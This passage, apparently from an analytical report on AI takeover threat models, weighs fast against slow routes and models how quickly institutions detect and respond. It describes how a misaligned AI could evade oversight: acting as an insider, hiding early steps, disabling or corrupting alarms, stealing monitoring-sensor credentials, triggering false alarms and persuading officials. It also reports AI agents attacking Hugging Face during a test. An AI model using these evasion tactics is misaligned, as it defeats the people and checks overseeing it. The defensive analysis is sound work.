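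The course analyses insiders separately, because employees can use their knowledge, access and authority to bypass some of the protection. A misaligned AI working for its own developer would be an insider. The method probably gives too favourable a result for such an AI, because it might skip the steps where outsiders get caught.

### Whether fast or slow routes are the greater danger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risks, which are abrupt catastrophes, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Accumulative risks cover more than persuasion, because they include harms that no AI intended. People who worry about decisive risks and people who worry about accumulative ones disagree about timing, and this disagreement matters for every takeover route.

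Those who fear fast routes point out that people do not think or decide any faster when events speed up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the history of the last century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In another version, events run at normal speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The paper is about technological change in general, and a hostile AI could make things worse by choosing when to act.

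Criminals have already nearly eliminated a delay that defenders relied on. Often one group breaks into a network and hands it to another that does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that once had a working day to deal with a minor alert now has almost no time before a serious attack can begin.

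Even if physical limits rule out a very fast takeover, as is often argued, governments may not use the extra time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe early signs, debate them and respond. But in February 2020, governments had weeks of warning about COVID-19, and most of them waited to act.

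People can make some decisions in advance, as the exchange did with its five-second trading pause, so that nobody has to decide during an attack. Speed alone has also not given anyone lasting power, as the Slammer worm showed. An AI that wanted lasting power would need to prepare, which would give institutions more time to respond.

Those who fear slow routes reply that institutions may waste that time too. Persuasion and growing dependence on AI produce no clear signal, and people may welcome every step. The people who should respond may also come to have reasons not to. In the European exercises, the government had publicly backed the dangerous model's developer, and Shamir and colleagues report that acting against it therefore meant admitting a governance failure. This gave ministers a motive for delay without any persuasion by an AI.

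As dependence on an AI grows, a government may take longer to react, and so have to start earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dependence becomes irreversible after five years. A government that always needs one month to act can wait until month 59. If the time needed starts at one month but doubles every year, because more of the government's staff and voters rely on the AI, the government has to start by about month 46. Any growth in reaction time moves the deadline for starting earlier.

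A commenter on *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism* compares such a spiral to a bank failure, slow and then sudden. An organisation may not discover that it can no longer do something until it tries, and by then it is too late. Governments could find out earlier by testing this deliberately, for instance by running a ministry without its AI systems for a day.

The strongest argument against fearing slow takeover routes is that they leave more time for detection. Suppose a two-month route has a 20% chance of detection each month, and a five-year route has a 2% chance. The total chance of detection is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for the quick route and 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ = 0.70 for the slow one. But this calculation assumes that each month's chance of detection is independent of the others. If there is a 50% chance that people would never regard the slow route as a problem, its total chance of detection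 falls to 0.35, about the same as the quick route's.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. He thinks people are unlikely to be so passive. People organise against technology that threatens their livelihoods, as English textile workers did in 1811 and unionised writers did over AI in 2023. Countries also adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a country that relied on it less might still be able to act after others could not. Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before such AI arrives.

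This is a good objection to scenarios in which a whole society drifts quietly into irrelevance. It is less reassuring about an AI that deliberately wins over officials, because protests about lost jobs might not remove an AI adviser that a minister trusts. Protests also have to succeed, and Jedlička acknowledges that the textile workers' machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

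Defenders can partly influence which kind of route an AI takes. Gruetzemacher builds on a proposal by Vermeer and Heitzenrater to base security on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get around. For example, robots might contain hardware that blocks any command without a valid cryptographic authorisation. An AI would then have to rely more on persuading people, who might refuse or report it. This helps if persuasion is likely to be noticed, but otherwise better security would push the AI towards the route that institutions watch least.

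The more serious gap in institutions' defences seems to be against slow preparation for a takeover. Fast cyberattacks at least have known remedies, such as automatic disconnection, even if few organisations have adapted them for AI. There is no agreement on what should trigger an alarm about AI persuasion, and no way to tell when dependence on AI has gone too far. Disease is the main exception, because an outbreak could overwhelm most institutions even if they had already decided how to respond.

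### How the verdicts change

The invented example from the Sandia method can show how much particular changes would matter. The table gives the chance that an institution responds in time, for institutions that originally needed one hour, three days and 45 days.

| Change | 1 hour | 3 days | 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Defenders' AI halves the chance of missing each step | Over 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
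| Pre-authorisation halves every response time | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| The AI halves the chance of detection at the first three steps | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| There is a 30% chance that the AI has disabled every alarm | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Staff act on only half of the alarms | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Defenders' own AI could produce the largest improvement, and some evidence suggests it helps. Hugging Face says AI-assisted detection first alerted it to the July 2026 attack. Better detection and faster analysis would improve the chances of regulators and militaries during cyber-led preparation, where doubt and attribution slow them down. They would do little against a disease that was already spreading.

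Slow responses also limit how much faster detection can help. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) models an attack that takes an average of 50 seconds to cause harm and 10 seconds to detect, with both times varying at random. If defenders could stop the attack the moment they detected it, they would prevent the harm 83% of the time. If stopping it took another 30 seconds, they would succeed only 46% of the time, and instant detection would raise that only to 55%.

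AI could also affect what governments decide. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, expect it to influence officials' perceptions and groupthink as well as how fast they decide. A government advised by a misaligned AI might very quickly make a decision that served the AI's goals. At the least, the people handling an incident should not depend on advice from the model they are investigating.

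Pre-authorisation helps when it shortens an institution's response enough to cross a critical detection point. In the example, it cuts the three-day response to a day and a half, so detection at the third step becomes useful. It cuts the 45-day response to about 22 days, which is still too long for detection at the second step to be useful. In the earlier comparison, automatic disconnection could change the result for incident teams facing cyber-led action from undecided to not outrun, at least on networks that have it.

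A pre-authorised response still needs a trigger that covers the right events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report only a short list of events, and only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, so the company might not have had to report it. The draft bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why it fits the incident poorly.

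Concealment hurts slow institutions most, because they rely on detecting the early steps, which an AI can most easily hide. The one-hour institution in the example loses little, since locking operators out of a power station is hard to disguise. All four "not outrun" verdicts in the comparison of routes and institutions would become undecided, because they assume early detection. But hiding also lengthens preparation, which gives defenders more time to find other traces.

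A corrupted alarm hurts a fast institution more than a slow one, because reacting quickly only helps if the signal arrives. It also breaks the assumption that each step of an attack has an independent chance of being detected, since one attack on a monitoring system can hide every later step. Sandia (2005) pointed out that earlier methods assessed computer security and physical security separately, and so missed an attacker who hacked a sensor before breaking in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents stole credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool.

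An alarm beyond the AI's reach would recover much of the loss. If the AI has a 30% chance of disabling all the ordinary alarms, adding a separate one with a 50% chance of detecting the last step would raise the one-hour institution's chance from 0.68 to 0.84. It would not help the slower institutions, which need warning of the earlier steps.

An AI could also make an alarm less reliable by triggering it falsely. Repeated false alarms might lead staff to ignore real ones. In the example, ignoring half of the real alarms does as much damage as a 30% chance of losing every alarm. False alarms might also lead an operator to turn off an automatic shutdown that kept interrupting its business. A false trail could direct a fast response at the wrong target, such as China in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.
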